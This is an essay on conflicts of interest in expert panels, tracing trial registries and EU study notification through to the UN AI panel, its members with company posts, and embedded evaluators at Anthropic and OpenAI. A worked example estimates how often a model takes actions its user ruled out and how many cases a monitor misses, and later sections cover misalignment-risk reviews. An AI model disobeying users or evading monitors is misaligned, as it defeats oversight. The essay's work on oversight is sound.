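Medicine deals with this problem by requiring researchers to register a trial publicly before they know how it will turn out. They list what they are testing, on how many patients, and which result they will treat as the main one. Anyone can then see if the trial is never published, or is published with a different main result. In the worked example, a register would list all ten tests, so a company that ran ten couldn't pass itself off as one that ran only five.

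Clinical trial registration began to spread quickly without a new law. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that, from the following year, they would stop publishing trials that researchers had not registered at the outset. Companies wanted to publish in those journals, so they registered their trials. They had to do this before seeing the results, so they couldn't register only the successes.

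Some evidence suggests that registration changed what researchers report. In a 2015 PLOS ONE paper, Kaplan and Irvin looked at large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers were declaring that outcome in advance. Other things changed over the same period, and better routine care might have made further improvements harder to find. But the drop is so large that it's hard to believe registration had no effect.

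Trial results have been harder to get than register entries. A 2007 US law requires the results of many trials to be posted on the public register, normally within a year of the trial finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in The Lancet in 2020 that 41% of the trials they checked had results posted on time and 64% had results posted at all. Companies did better than universities. The government could fine those who were late, but at that point it had never done so.

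Reviewers can also know that a trial exists and still not have its data. *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides* (Mie and Rudén, 2023) describes the case of Tamiflu, a flu drug thought to reduce the risk of serious complications. Its maker, Roche, withheld some of its trial data from independent reviewers for several years. Once the reviewers could include those data, the evidence no longer supported that belief.

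### Advance notice of studies in the EU

The EU has gone further for food and pesticides. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019), a company that commissions a study to support an application must notify EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, without delay, giving the study's title and scope, the laboratory, the start date and the planned finish date. Laboratories in the EU must notify EFSA too, so a company could usually keep a study secret only if the laboratory also broke the rules. An application is invalid if, without a valid reason, it leaves out a study the company had notified or includes one it hadn't. The company can correct this and reapply, but must then wait six months before the authorities take up the application.

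The rule took effect in March 2021, and EFSA (2024) counted 26,473 notified studies by November 2024. When a company applies to make a health claim for a food, member states' authorities also check that it has complied, according to EFSA's *MS role in managing applications for regulated products* (2026). But the count of notified studies can't show whether companies now hide less, because it leaves out studies that were never notified.

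Mie and Rudén found undisclosed studies by comparing what companies had submitted to US and EU regulators. They looked at studies of whether pesticides harm the developing brain, in which researchers dose pregnant rats and then examine their young. They identified 35 that companies had given to the US Environmental Protection Agency and for which they could also see the EU application. Companies had not disclosed 9 of these (26%) to the EU authorities, although EU law had for about three decades required them to submit every study they conducted or justify leaving it out. Mie and Rudén judged that 7 of the 9 had an actual or potential effect on regulation.

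This is a small sample of one kind of test, so 26% is not a good estimate for pesticides in general. It could be too low even for this kind, because the method can't detect studies that a company hid from regulators on both sides of the Atlantic. The comparison mostly covers studies from before 2021, so it shows why the EU needed advance notice but not whether the new rule works. Repeating it for studies begun since then could show this. The European Commission also had to evaluate EFSA's performance by 28 March 2026, but according to DG SANTE's *Information on Commission’s evaluation of EFSA’s performance (2017-2024)* (2024), the evaluation covers less than four years of the new system.

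Mie and Rudén suggest that authorities go further by comparing files with regulators abroad and checking applications against the lists of studies that certified laboratories keep. They would also make non-disclosure a serious legal risk. Their most ambitious proposal is for authorities to commission the studies themselves, so that the company never controls the results. This would also take the choice of methods away from the company, which no register can do.

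The new system also lets the public read and comment on applications, though few people do. By November 2024 EFSA had held 692 consultations on companies' applications and study plans, which drew 56 comments in total, while a single consultation on the assessment of glyphosate drew 465. Openness seems to attract outside scrutiny mainly when a chemical is already well known, so a panel that publishes companies' evidence still needs its own people to read it. NutraIngredients' *EFSA puts F&B at ‘competitive disadvantage’* (2025) reported that companies complain about the paperwork.

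### What a panel can do without legal power

The EU can enforce its rule because it controls approval. A six-month delay costs a company money, and a refusal costs it much more. Where the EU can declare an application invalid, an international panel could only report that the company had not cooperated. Even the EU's powers did not stop companies from withholding the nine studies that Mie and Rudén found.

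The medical journals are a more encouraging precedent, since they had no legal power either. Companies wanted to publish in them, so the journals made registering a trial a condition of publication. A panel could likewise refuse to consider any test that the company had not announced before running it. A company that expected good results would have a reason to announce its tests, and the panel would notice if it then left out a bad result. But this only works on companies that want the panel to consider their evidence. A company that expects bad results can submit nothing, and without a law nobody can make it announce its tests. The panel would then depend on whatever regulators had already obtained, as IARC largely did with glyphosate.

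How easily a company can run a test also matters. A two-year study on hundreds of rats needs a laboratory, a contract and a lot of money, so it is difficult to run one without leaving a trace. A software company can run a test on its own computers overnight, see the result, and announce the "real" test the next morning. A register would then show five tests, all announced in advance and all with clean results, and the panel still wouldn't know how many others the company had run.

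## Who sits on AI panels and whose evidence they use

The UN's scientific panel on AI cannot make developers announce their tests or hand over the results. It has to rely on what companies publish, what outside researchers find and what its own members know, and some of those members work for AI companies. Company staff comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, but EU law bars them from the EU's scientific panel on AI.

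### What the UN's founding resolution allows

Governments created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives it 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as representatives of an employer or a government. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. They publish one summary report a year and shorter briefs when they see a need. Their work doesn't cover military uses of AI.

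Candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must continue to do so. An earlier draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, only encouraged disclosure, set no limit on members from one organisation, and did not require donations to be public. The final text is stricter on all three points, but it dropped the draft's explicit mention of "potential and perceived" conflicts.

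The AI panel's resolution doesn't specify who examines the disclosures, whether the public can see them, or when a member has to step aside. Oweke explains in his Council on Foreign Relations article that governments couldn't agree on detailed working principles and settled for a vague text. In the IPCC and IPBES, the biodiversity body, a plenary of all member governments decides the conflict of interest policy. The resolution set out no process for writing one for the AI panel.

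Under its mandate, the panel must analyse "existing research" in its reports, so it has no authority to run its own tests. It may also "consult informally" with outside experts, such as engineers who helped to build a model and can quickly clear up misunderstandings about it. But the resolution doesn't require the panel to keep a record of these conversations, whereas anyone can look up what an oil company's reviewer told the IPCC.

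The panel's support staff must work within the UN's existing resources, so the resolution invites governments, companies and foundations to contribute. An AI developer could therefore help fund the panel that assesses it, as long as the contribution is public. No donor so far is an AI developer. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of a philanthropic group set up by eBay's founder.

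### Eight members with company posts

The short biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* show that eight of the forty members currently hold a post at a company.

| Member | Post |
| --- | --- |
| Joëlle Barral | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind |
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
| Maximilian Nickel | Research director at Meta |
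| Silvio Savarese | Chief scientist at Salesforce, and a Stanford professor |
| Andrei Neznamov | Managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops AI |
| Román Orús | Co-founder and chief scientific officer of Multiverse Computing |
| Tuka Alhanai | Founding partner of Ghamut, an AI services firm, and a university researcher |
| Awa Bousso Dramé | Chief executive of CoastGIS |

Three more have founded companies. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, Vukosi Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI and Piotr Sankowski co-founded MIM Solutions. The members' biographies are two or three sentences long and aren't declarations of interests, and they don't show whether these founders still own shares. The count of eleven members with business interests is probably too low, because Leslie Teo's biography mentions "multiple boards" without naming them and Lior Rokach's mentions "entrepreneurial impact"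 without naming a company.

The posts also differ widely in how much they matter, because Google and Meta could lose a great deal from a finding about the most capable models, while Dramé's firm has little to gain from one.

The limit of two members per nationality does not restrain American companies, whose four employees on the panel are nationals of France, Ethiopia, Germany and Italy. The panel's two Americans are both professors. The limit on affiliation stops one company from packing the panel but does not cap the total number of members from industry, since twenty companies with two employees each would satisfy it.

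The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed that each working group include at most three experts with industry ties. Most company knowledge would have come through a separate advisory council of large developers, small developers and firms that use AI, with a second council for civil society. The UN instead made company staff full members. Under the rules of IARC, the cancer agency, Meta's research director could probably have joined a review of Meta's models only as an invited specialist, with no say in the conclusion. The AI panel has published no such restriction.

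More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel, or about 65 for each seat, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, so it's hard to argue that the UN had nobody else to choose from. But academics often don't know how the leading developers work, because private companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, by the panel's own figures. That is a good reason to include company staff, but a weaker reason to let them draft findings about their employers' products. The UN had also appointed company staff before. Its temporary advisory body on AI included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, according to the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*.

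Members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The promise bars them from following a company's orders, but a company's research director can know which findings her employer would dislike without being told.

### The preliminary report

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July. In between, it held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. The panel says it will consult outside experts more widely later, so the preliminary report doesn't seem to have gone through anything like the IPCC's two rounds of review.

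The haste led to small errors. The summary gives the share of jobs in 2018 that were new since 1945 as over 60%, while the economy chapter gives roughly 60% and 1940. The reference list includes the same report twice under different numbers. Neither error changes a conclusion, but an outside reviewer would probably have caught both.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that the companies under evaluation largely design the safety tests themselves. The law requires some disclosure, but government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Assurance that a model is safe therefore depends largely on "developer goodwill". The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, where outsiders carry out standardised assessments. It also says that developers set their own thresholds for when a model is too risky to release, and that no outsider verifies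 those thresholds.

This describes selective disclosure, or at least the conditions for it. (Anthropic and OpenAI gave a few outside evaluators, called embedded assessors, access close to that of employees, but only after the report.) The report has no method section explaining how the panel allowed for this problem in its own findings, which is surprising given how clearly the panel sees it.

### Five claims and where they come from

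The report has 386 references, so a reader can check its sources. Five of its claims show how much they vary.

| Claim in the report | Source it cites | Kind of source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code | A blog post by Google's chief executive | Company |
| Anthropic's Mythos model found many old flaws in widely used software | Two Anthropic web pages and a post by Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser | Company |
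| A health assistant reached 93% accuracy in sorting patients, against 85% for a foreign rival | A trade magazine's article about a product of Sber, the group built around Sberbank | Company product, reported in the trade press |
| 74% of surveyed European secondary pupils expect AI to matter in their careers | A Vodafone Foundation report, with an OECD volume cited alongside | Company-funded |
| AI has had almost no effect on jobs, hours or pay in Denmark | A working paper by two economists, Humlum and Vestergaard | Independent |

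Three of these five are company claims, but the five are not a random sample, so that proportion can't be applied to the whole report. A researcher could measure the overall share by coding all 386 references in the same way. The five do show that "company evidence" covers claims of very different quality.

The figure of 75% of code written by AI comes from Google alone, but the panel attributes it to "AI developers" in general. Google sells AI for writing code, so it has good reason to announce a high figure. A company where AI writes a third of the code has less reason to publish its figure, so generalising from the figures companies volunteer will tend to give too high a number. The panel wrote "reportedly" but still used the figure to support a warning about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development.

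The claims about Mythos are better than their sources suggest. Anthropic restricted access to the model, so most outsiders couldn't test it. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objects that the panel relied on a closed circle of three documents by interested parties. It also complains that the panel's evidence stops at the model's launch on 7 April, but the Mozilla post dates from May.

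But other people can check whether a software flaw exists. If Anthropic says its model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, the volunteers who maintain OpenBSD can look for it in the code, so a company would be foolish to invent one.

They can't check how many attempts the model needed, how many of its reports were false alarms or how much help people gave it. A model that finds ten real flaws in twenty reports is far more useful than one that finds ten in two thousand, but a list of the ten flaws looks the same in both cases. So the panel could safely report that the model found these flaws, but it should have been more careful about drawing general conclusions about attackers and defenders.

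Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The panel calls this a 1,000% surge, but the increase is at least 1,300%. Mozilla knows how many bugs it fixed and gains little by exaggerating its own browser's flaws, but part of the increase may come from people looking much harder than before.

The health assistant is the most awkward case because it is a product of Sberbank, where one of the panel's members, Neznamov, is a managing director. The passage describes it only as an assistant in a national digital health application. The names of the product and its owner appear only in the list of references, inside the web address of the magazine's article. A health minister would have to read that address closely, and then look up the members' jobs elsewhere, to discover the connection. Nothing shows that Neznamov supplied the claim or wrote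 the sentence, and the figures may well be right.

The panel also doesn't say how many cases the test used. With 100 separate cases for each assistant, a gap between 93% and 85% would narrowly miss the usual standard for statistical significance. With 1,000 each, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a gap that large. A panel member with a rival product might have asked how many cases there were.

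Vodafone's funding seems less worrying, because a telephone company has no obvious stake in whether teenagers expect to use AI at work. The Danish study has no company behind it, and it gives a less dramatic picture of AI than developers usually do. The panel compares it with American research that found employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to other workers. It concludes that the effects depend on a country's institutions. The panel was right to present the conflicting findings together and try to explain them, though differences in the studies' methods could also explain some of the gap.

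The panel warns elsewhere about "AI washing", its term for exaggerated claims about what AI can do or has done. It applies the warning to companies that blame layoffs on AI, but it could also have applied it to its own sources.

### What the critics say and how the UN answers

A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) responded with *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They argue that the panel can't call developers' self-assessment a structural weakness and then rely on the same evidence without explaining how it corrects for the problem. The examples above largely support their criticism.

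The argument is a little weaker because it also includes "developer-adjacent" evidence, such as METR's estimates of how fast the tasks AI agents can complete are getting longer. METR is a non-profit that tests companies' models. It needs the developers' cooperation to test models before release, which is a reason for some caution, but its estimates are more independent than a chief executive's blog post.

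Tucker and colleagues also want more information about the panel's funding and its members' interests. The panel names its donors but gives no amounts or conditions, and doesn't say which gave cash and which gave help in kind. It has not published individual members' declarations of interest. The critics say this is "not evidence of capture", and they are right by Carpenter and Moss's test, because nobody has shown that a company tried to shift the report's findings or that the findings moved away from the evidence. If companies did try, they had little success, because the report warns that safeguards are falling behind and that a few firms hold too much power.

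Another complaint is that the report obscures disagreement. Its members declare "broad consensus", and none has to endorse every point, but readers can't tell which points anyone disputed. Governments would surely want to know whether the members from Google DeepMind and Meta agreed with the passage on developer goodwill or objected to it. Tucker and colleagues suggest recording minority views, as the ozone panels do. They also propose published declarations, a standing committee that can order recusal, and pooled funding that no single donor controls.

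The critics have ties of their own. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the website that published the article has received grants from the Omidyar Network. Neither tie weakens their argument, and readers can judge that for themselves because the article discloses both.

In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such ties are harder to judge than a job at Google. Suppose a professor's institute depends on grants from a philanthropist who also owns shares in an AI company. The professor earns nothing if the shares go up, but the philanthropist does, and the professor wants the grants to continue. An IPCC-style form that asks about research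 funding should reveal the grants but might not reveal the philanthropist's shares.

It's also unclear in which direction such a tie would bias a report. Some wealthy donors who invested early in AI companies also pay for research on the dangers of AI, and a report that stresses those dangers could lead to rules that cost the companies money. But Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* calls warnings about existential risk "free advertising" for developers, because they make the products sound powerful. If a tie could plausibly bias a report in either direction, readers can't know which way to correct for it. They can only ask for the tie to be made public and for someone without it to check the text.

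The UN's general answer on independence, given in its FAQ, is that members must disclose their interests and serve in a personal capacity, which "helps to ensure" that their advice is impartial. This answer is weak, because research on medical advisers suggests that private disclosure helps only if somebody acts on it. No member seems to have published a reply to Tucker and colleagues.

The FAQ is more convincing about governments. Tucker and colleagues asked whether states could filter the panel's findings, as they do with an IPCC summary. According to the FAQ, the findings are not subject to UN review or approval. This rules out influence through government approval, which served fossil fuel interests best at the IPCC.

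Governments still have some influence over the panel because they will consider in 2027 whether it should continue in its present form. Its next report is due in May of that year. The panel's support staff work under the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy aims. According to Oweke, governments had not wanted to give that office the role. The panel has tried to limit the office's influence by having its drafting assistants, who work for the United Nations University, answer to panel members on content.

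### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report came first. Governments agreed on it at the summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and the 2026 edition appeared in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who also co-chairs the UN panel, leads the report, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl are listed next as authors. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 governments and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel.

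Companies take part mainly as reviewers. Staff at leading developers have commented on drafts, as have people from civil society, but the writers keep full discretion over the content. This is close to an arrangement in which companies supply evidence but do not draft the text. For example, a developer's engineer can tell the writers that they have misunderstood a test, and the writers can check this and decide whether to revise.

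The Safety Report's review process is less open than the IPCC's. The report names its reviewers but doesn't publish a comparable record of their comments and the authors' replies, so readers have to trust that a sentence was softened in response to a better argument. That trust may well be justified, but the EU's glyphosate review showed how hard it is to tell a correction from a redraft when only the authors can see the comments.

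The two reports are also less independent of each other than they appear. The UN panel cites the Safety Report at least seven times, including to support its central statement that safety depends on developer goodwill and its warning that governments may have to act before the evidence is clear. Someone who reads both might think that two expert groups had reached the same conclusion separately, but the second group was partly repeating the first, and Bengio helped to lead both. This is not a financial conflict of interest, and there is nothing wrong with Bengio supporting the same conclusion in both reports, but a government should count the finding only once. The UN panel could easily copy IARC's rule that someone unconnected with a study leads the discussion of it.

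### The EU's scientific panel

The EU set stricter requirements for the scientific panel created by its AI Act, which became law in 2024. The panel helps enforce the Act's rules on the most capable models, and its experts must demonstrate independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. A current employee of Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Meta could not plausibly do so, nor could several other members of the UN panel.

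The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) worried that even this would allow too much industry influence. Its letter to the European Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), argued that AI companies had spent years paying for think tanks and academic research to influence regulators indirectly. ICCL objected to the Act's instruction to "actively manage" conflicts of interest. Quoting David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, it said that conflicts had to be eliminated because nobody could manage them.

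ICCL also warns in its letter that if a panel member has a conflict of interest, a company that dislikes a decision can challenge it in court for lack of impartiality. It cites a March 2024 case about a medicine in which such a challenge succeeded. Strict rules therefore protect the regulator from legal challenges as well as from companies' influence.

ICCL is less persuasive when it says the Commission won't struggle to find enough neutral experts. Its letter also quotes an American official who said that truly neutral academic experts were becoming rare. Both could be true if Europe has many excellent researchers without industry money, but the letter gives no evidence that it does.

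The law as adopted falls between the two. It bars people who aren't independent of providers and requires officials to prevent and manage conflicts of interest that may still arise among the rest. Each expert must draw up a declaration of interests, which the public can read. In March 2025 the Commission adopted detailed rules for a panel of up to 60 people. Much depends on how the Commission interprets independence, since a professor with no job at a company may still run a laboratory on a company's grants or free computing power.

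The EU can exclude company staff from its panel because it doesn't need their goodwill to get evidence. Under the Act, regulators can require developers to hand over documents, and the panel's experts may examine some of them. Including company staff would make this harder, because no developer would want a rival's employee reading its confidential test results. The UN panel has no such power. Removing its eight members with company posts would deprive it of some of its knowledge of how developers work, without giving it any new right to see their data.

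ICCL acknowledged that the Commission might run short of independent experts. It suggested that people with industry ties could then join the Act's separate advisory forum and give their views there, rather than sit on the scientific panel.

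## Rules for using developers' evidence without ceding the conclusions

A panel can use what developers know and still write its own conclusions if it keeps the job of supplying evidence apart from the job of judging it. Seven rules would do most of the work. Each answers a failure that has already happened, either in medicine, in an older assessment or in AI:

1. The panel publishes its questions, with definitions, before it sees any company data. A developer that can pick the question hardly needs to hide results. The industry-funded studies of heart drugs were accurate about irregular heartbeats, but patients needed to know about deaths.
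2. The developer lists every study it has on the question, including unfavourable and unfinished ones, and a named officer signs a statement that the list is complete. The panel then chooses which studies to read in full. This is the main defence against selective disclosure.
3. The panel labels each piece of evidence with who produced it and who could check it. The UN panel's preliminary report turned one company's figure into a claim about "AI developers" in general, and its readers had to study a web address to learn that a health assistant belonged to a member's employer.
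4. An independent evaluator repeats the test, or inspects the records, behind any figure that a conclusion depends on. Otherwise the panel can only take the company's word or ignore the figure.
5. Developers may correct facts in passages about their own products, and the panel publishes their comments with its replies. In the EU's glyphosate review, outsiders couldn't tell a correction from a redraft because they saw neither the requests nor the changes.
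6. Members with a stake in a question withdraw from drafting and deciding the answer, but colleagues can still question them. IARC's invited specialists have a similar role. FDA advisers with ties to a single company voted its way more often, and their disclosures didn't prevent that.
7. The report records disagreement among members and names any developer that refused to supply evidence. The UN panel's "broad consensus" left readers guessing who disagreed with what, and a refusal that nobody reports costs a company nothing.

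Published proposals for the UN panel support the rules on labels, comments, recusal and dissent. Tucker and colleagues ask the panel to explain how it weighs the origin of its evidence, and to publish the submissions it receives and its responses to experts' feedback. They also want the report to give each position and its basis when members disagree. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, propose excluding anyone with current ties to industry or government from the committee that drafts the annual report. They also suggest that the report include every credible position on an issue.

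The other rules are inferences from the cases. Trial registers and the EU's advance notice of studies suggest fixing the questions in advance and demanding a complete list. I added the officer's signature so that an omission would make the signed statement false, which is harder to explain away than an oversight. The rule on independent checking comes mainly from the glyphosate case, where reviewers with no stake in the answer could disagree with the companies because they had the companies' tumour counts.

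METR, the non-profit that tests companies' models, already follows versions of two rules. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks from AI that automates research. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's account, and listed the differences between the two reviews. In the second, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also tries to mark every place where non-public evidence influenced a conclusion.

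A signed list of tests has a weakness in AI, because a company can run a test overnight and leave it off. An evaluator inside the company could check the list against the company's test logs. Staff could still run tests outside the logged systems, but they would have to organise a deception, which is riskier than forgetting to list a test.

### How often does a model disobey?

Suppose a developer offers a panel some unpublished figures. Over three months, customers gave its model 200,000 tasks, and the company's automatic monitor found 60 (3 in every 10,000) in which the model did something the user had told it not to do.

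The panel has already published its question, which is how often a model takes an action its user has ruled out, whether or not the user notices. The developer therefore can't switch to counting complaints, which would give a lower figure.

The signed list then shows an analysis that the developer hadn't offered. Of the 200,000 tasks, 20,000 ran for more than an hour, and these produced 40 of the 60 cases. The rate for long tasks is 20 in 10,000, nearly seven times the overall rate. The company's first figure was true, but it would have misled anyone planning to give the model long tasks.

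An independent evaluator reads the 60 flagged cases and agrees with the monitor about all of them. Finding out how many cases the monitor missed is much harder. The evaluator reads 3,000 of the unflagged tasks, drawn at random, and finds no disobedience. If the monitor had missed 1 case in every 1,000 tasks, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding none in a sample of that size, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that the monitor missed fewer. But 1 in 1,000 would still mean 200 missed cases, which, added to the 60 flagged ones, would make the true rate 13 in 10,000.

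A sample of 30,000 with no missed cases would lower that limit to 4 in 10,000. One person reading them at five minutes each would need well over a year. The evaluator would probably need an AI model to do the first reading. That model should come from a different developer, because the company's own might overlook the same things as the monitor.

| What the evaluator managed | What the panel could write |
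| --- | --- |
| Confirmed: read the flagged cases and 30,000 others | "This model did something its user had ruled out in 3 to 4 of every 10,000 customer tasks, and in 20 to 30 of every 10,000 that ran for over an hour." |
| Partly checked: read the flagged cases and 3,000 others | "The company reports a rate of 3 in 10,000. An independent evaluator confirmed those cases but could not rule out a rate as high as 13 in 10,000." |
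| Unchecked | "The company says the rate was 3 in 10,000. No outsider has checked this, and none of our conclusions depend on it." |
| The company refused access | "We asked for the company's records and it declined, so we cannot say how often this model disobeys its users." |

The range for long tasks is wider because only about 3,000 of the 30,000 records would be of long tasks. All four sentences are about one company's model. To say anything about AI models in general, the panel would need answers from several developers who had used the same definition.

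The panel should choose its own wording even when it trusts a developer's figure. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just under two in the private version of the same document and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Both wordings fit the number, but readers of the public version would probably have assumed a figure well below two.

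### What Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted

The disobedience example assumes that an outsider can access the records. In the autumn of 2026, two developers gave partial access to evaluators, but not to an international panel. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

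The details of Anthropic's terms below come from a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). OpenAI's terms differ between assessors, and the clearest public statement of them is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Transluce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Six METR staff use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk team does, but don't get customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture | For six weeks, staff whom OpenAI has approved see a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
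| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories and decides what falls into them | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Delay | Anthropic cannot veto publication | OpenAI receives the report before release |
| Payment | METR took none for its November assessment but got free use of Anthropic's models | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
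| Freedom to publish | Its own analysis of risks, incidents and safeguards, and a statement of what access it had | Its own report, including what OpenAI refused to show it, but no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI's protocols also include disclosure periods, which let it ask assessors to hold back a publication. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, and those on the lowest need its approval to publish anything, though its terms apply only to METR for now.

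In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like" access. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

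Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. It agreed not to publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. A panel should refuse this condition, which is quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In the disobedience example, a signature commits the company to a complete list, but here the company can withhold its signature to keep an inconvenient remark out of print, although Apollo may report that it did so. Apollo's redaction term is better than Transluce's, since it bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

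The ban on publishing results about internal models would hurt a panel most. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Transluce will study at least one such model but can share what it finds only with OpenAI and its board's safety committee. The public report would cover only models that governments could already have tested.

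The exclusion of customer data is nearly as serious a problem. Under Anthropic's terms, even METR's team could not confirm the disobedience figures, because the tasks belong to customers. An evaluator could write its own detection program, have the company run it on the records and see only the counts and some anonymised cases, but it would have to rely on the company to run the program on every record. Companies can more easily give evaluators access to records of how their own staff use a model, and Apollo's assessment covers internal use at OpenAI.

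METR has already published one large assessment from inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked there for over eleven weeks, with a workload equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

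METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said it did so to avoid helping other developers. METR included a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. A panel could cite the conclusions with a note that an independent evaluator saw the evidence but readers can't. Conclusions supported this way are much better evidence than a company's blog post, but clearly worse than a study anyone can repeat.

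### Does close access make evaluators dependent?

An evaluator that needs a company's permission to work has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the company doesn't pay it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, flatly answers no. METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke its access at will, and METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but banks can't remove those examiners.

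METR's own account is the best evidence that dependence on developers matters. From February to March 2026, it assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that its relationships with the companies shaped the process. The companies could drop out without METR disclosing it, they approved which non-public facts appeared, and METR left out some unflattering claims.

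METR has still criticized a developer that gave it access, though. In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low, but credited this mainly to the models' limited abilities and not to the company's safeguards. They said the private version of the report made some dangers look worse, and the monitoring weaker, than they would have expected from the public version. The older terms that applied to this review allowed Anthropic to veto it, but the company made no redactions. This is reassuring about one review, but outsiders can't tell how many criticisms evaluators decide not to write.

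METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which makes it a little more independent because it could survive losing one of them. But a reputation for harshness might drive several away at once. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. It will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. A panel should probably label Goodfire's findings as company evidence until someone else has checked them.

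Independent funding would make evaluators less dependent on developers. Anthropic says that evaluators' funding should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund, as 春夏冬 reports, but neither source exists yet, so it pays the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation work. By 15 December 2026, it plans to publish a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Funding wouldn't settle who controls evaluators' access, so the evaluator also needs a fixed term that the company can't cut short, and the panel needs more than one evaluator to choose from.

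### Would companies exploit the procedure?

People who want companies excluded would say that companies exploit every channel they get, and the seven rules leave several open. A developer could send the panel more studies than it can assess, as happened when industry papers overwhelmed the German institute that worked on glyphosate. The list protects against this fairly well because it is short and limited to what the panel wants. A developer could also correct only the errors that make it look bad, as the gas company's reviewer did, so the panel should also send the same passage to a rival firm or an insurer.

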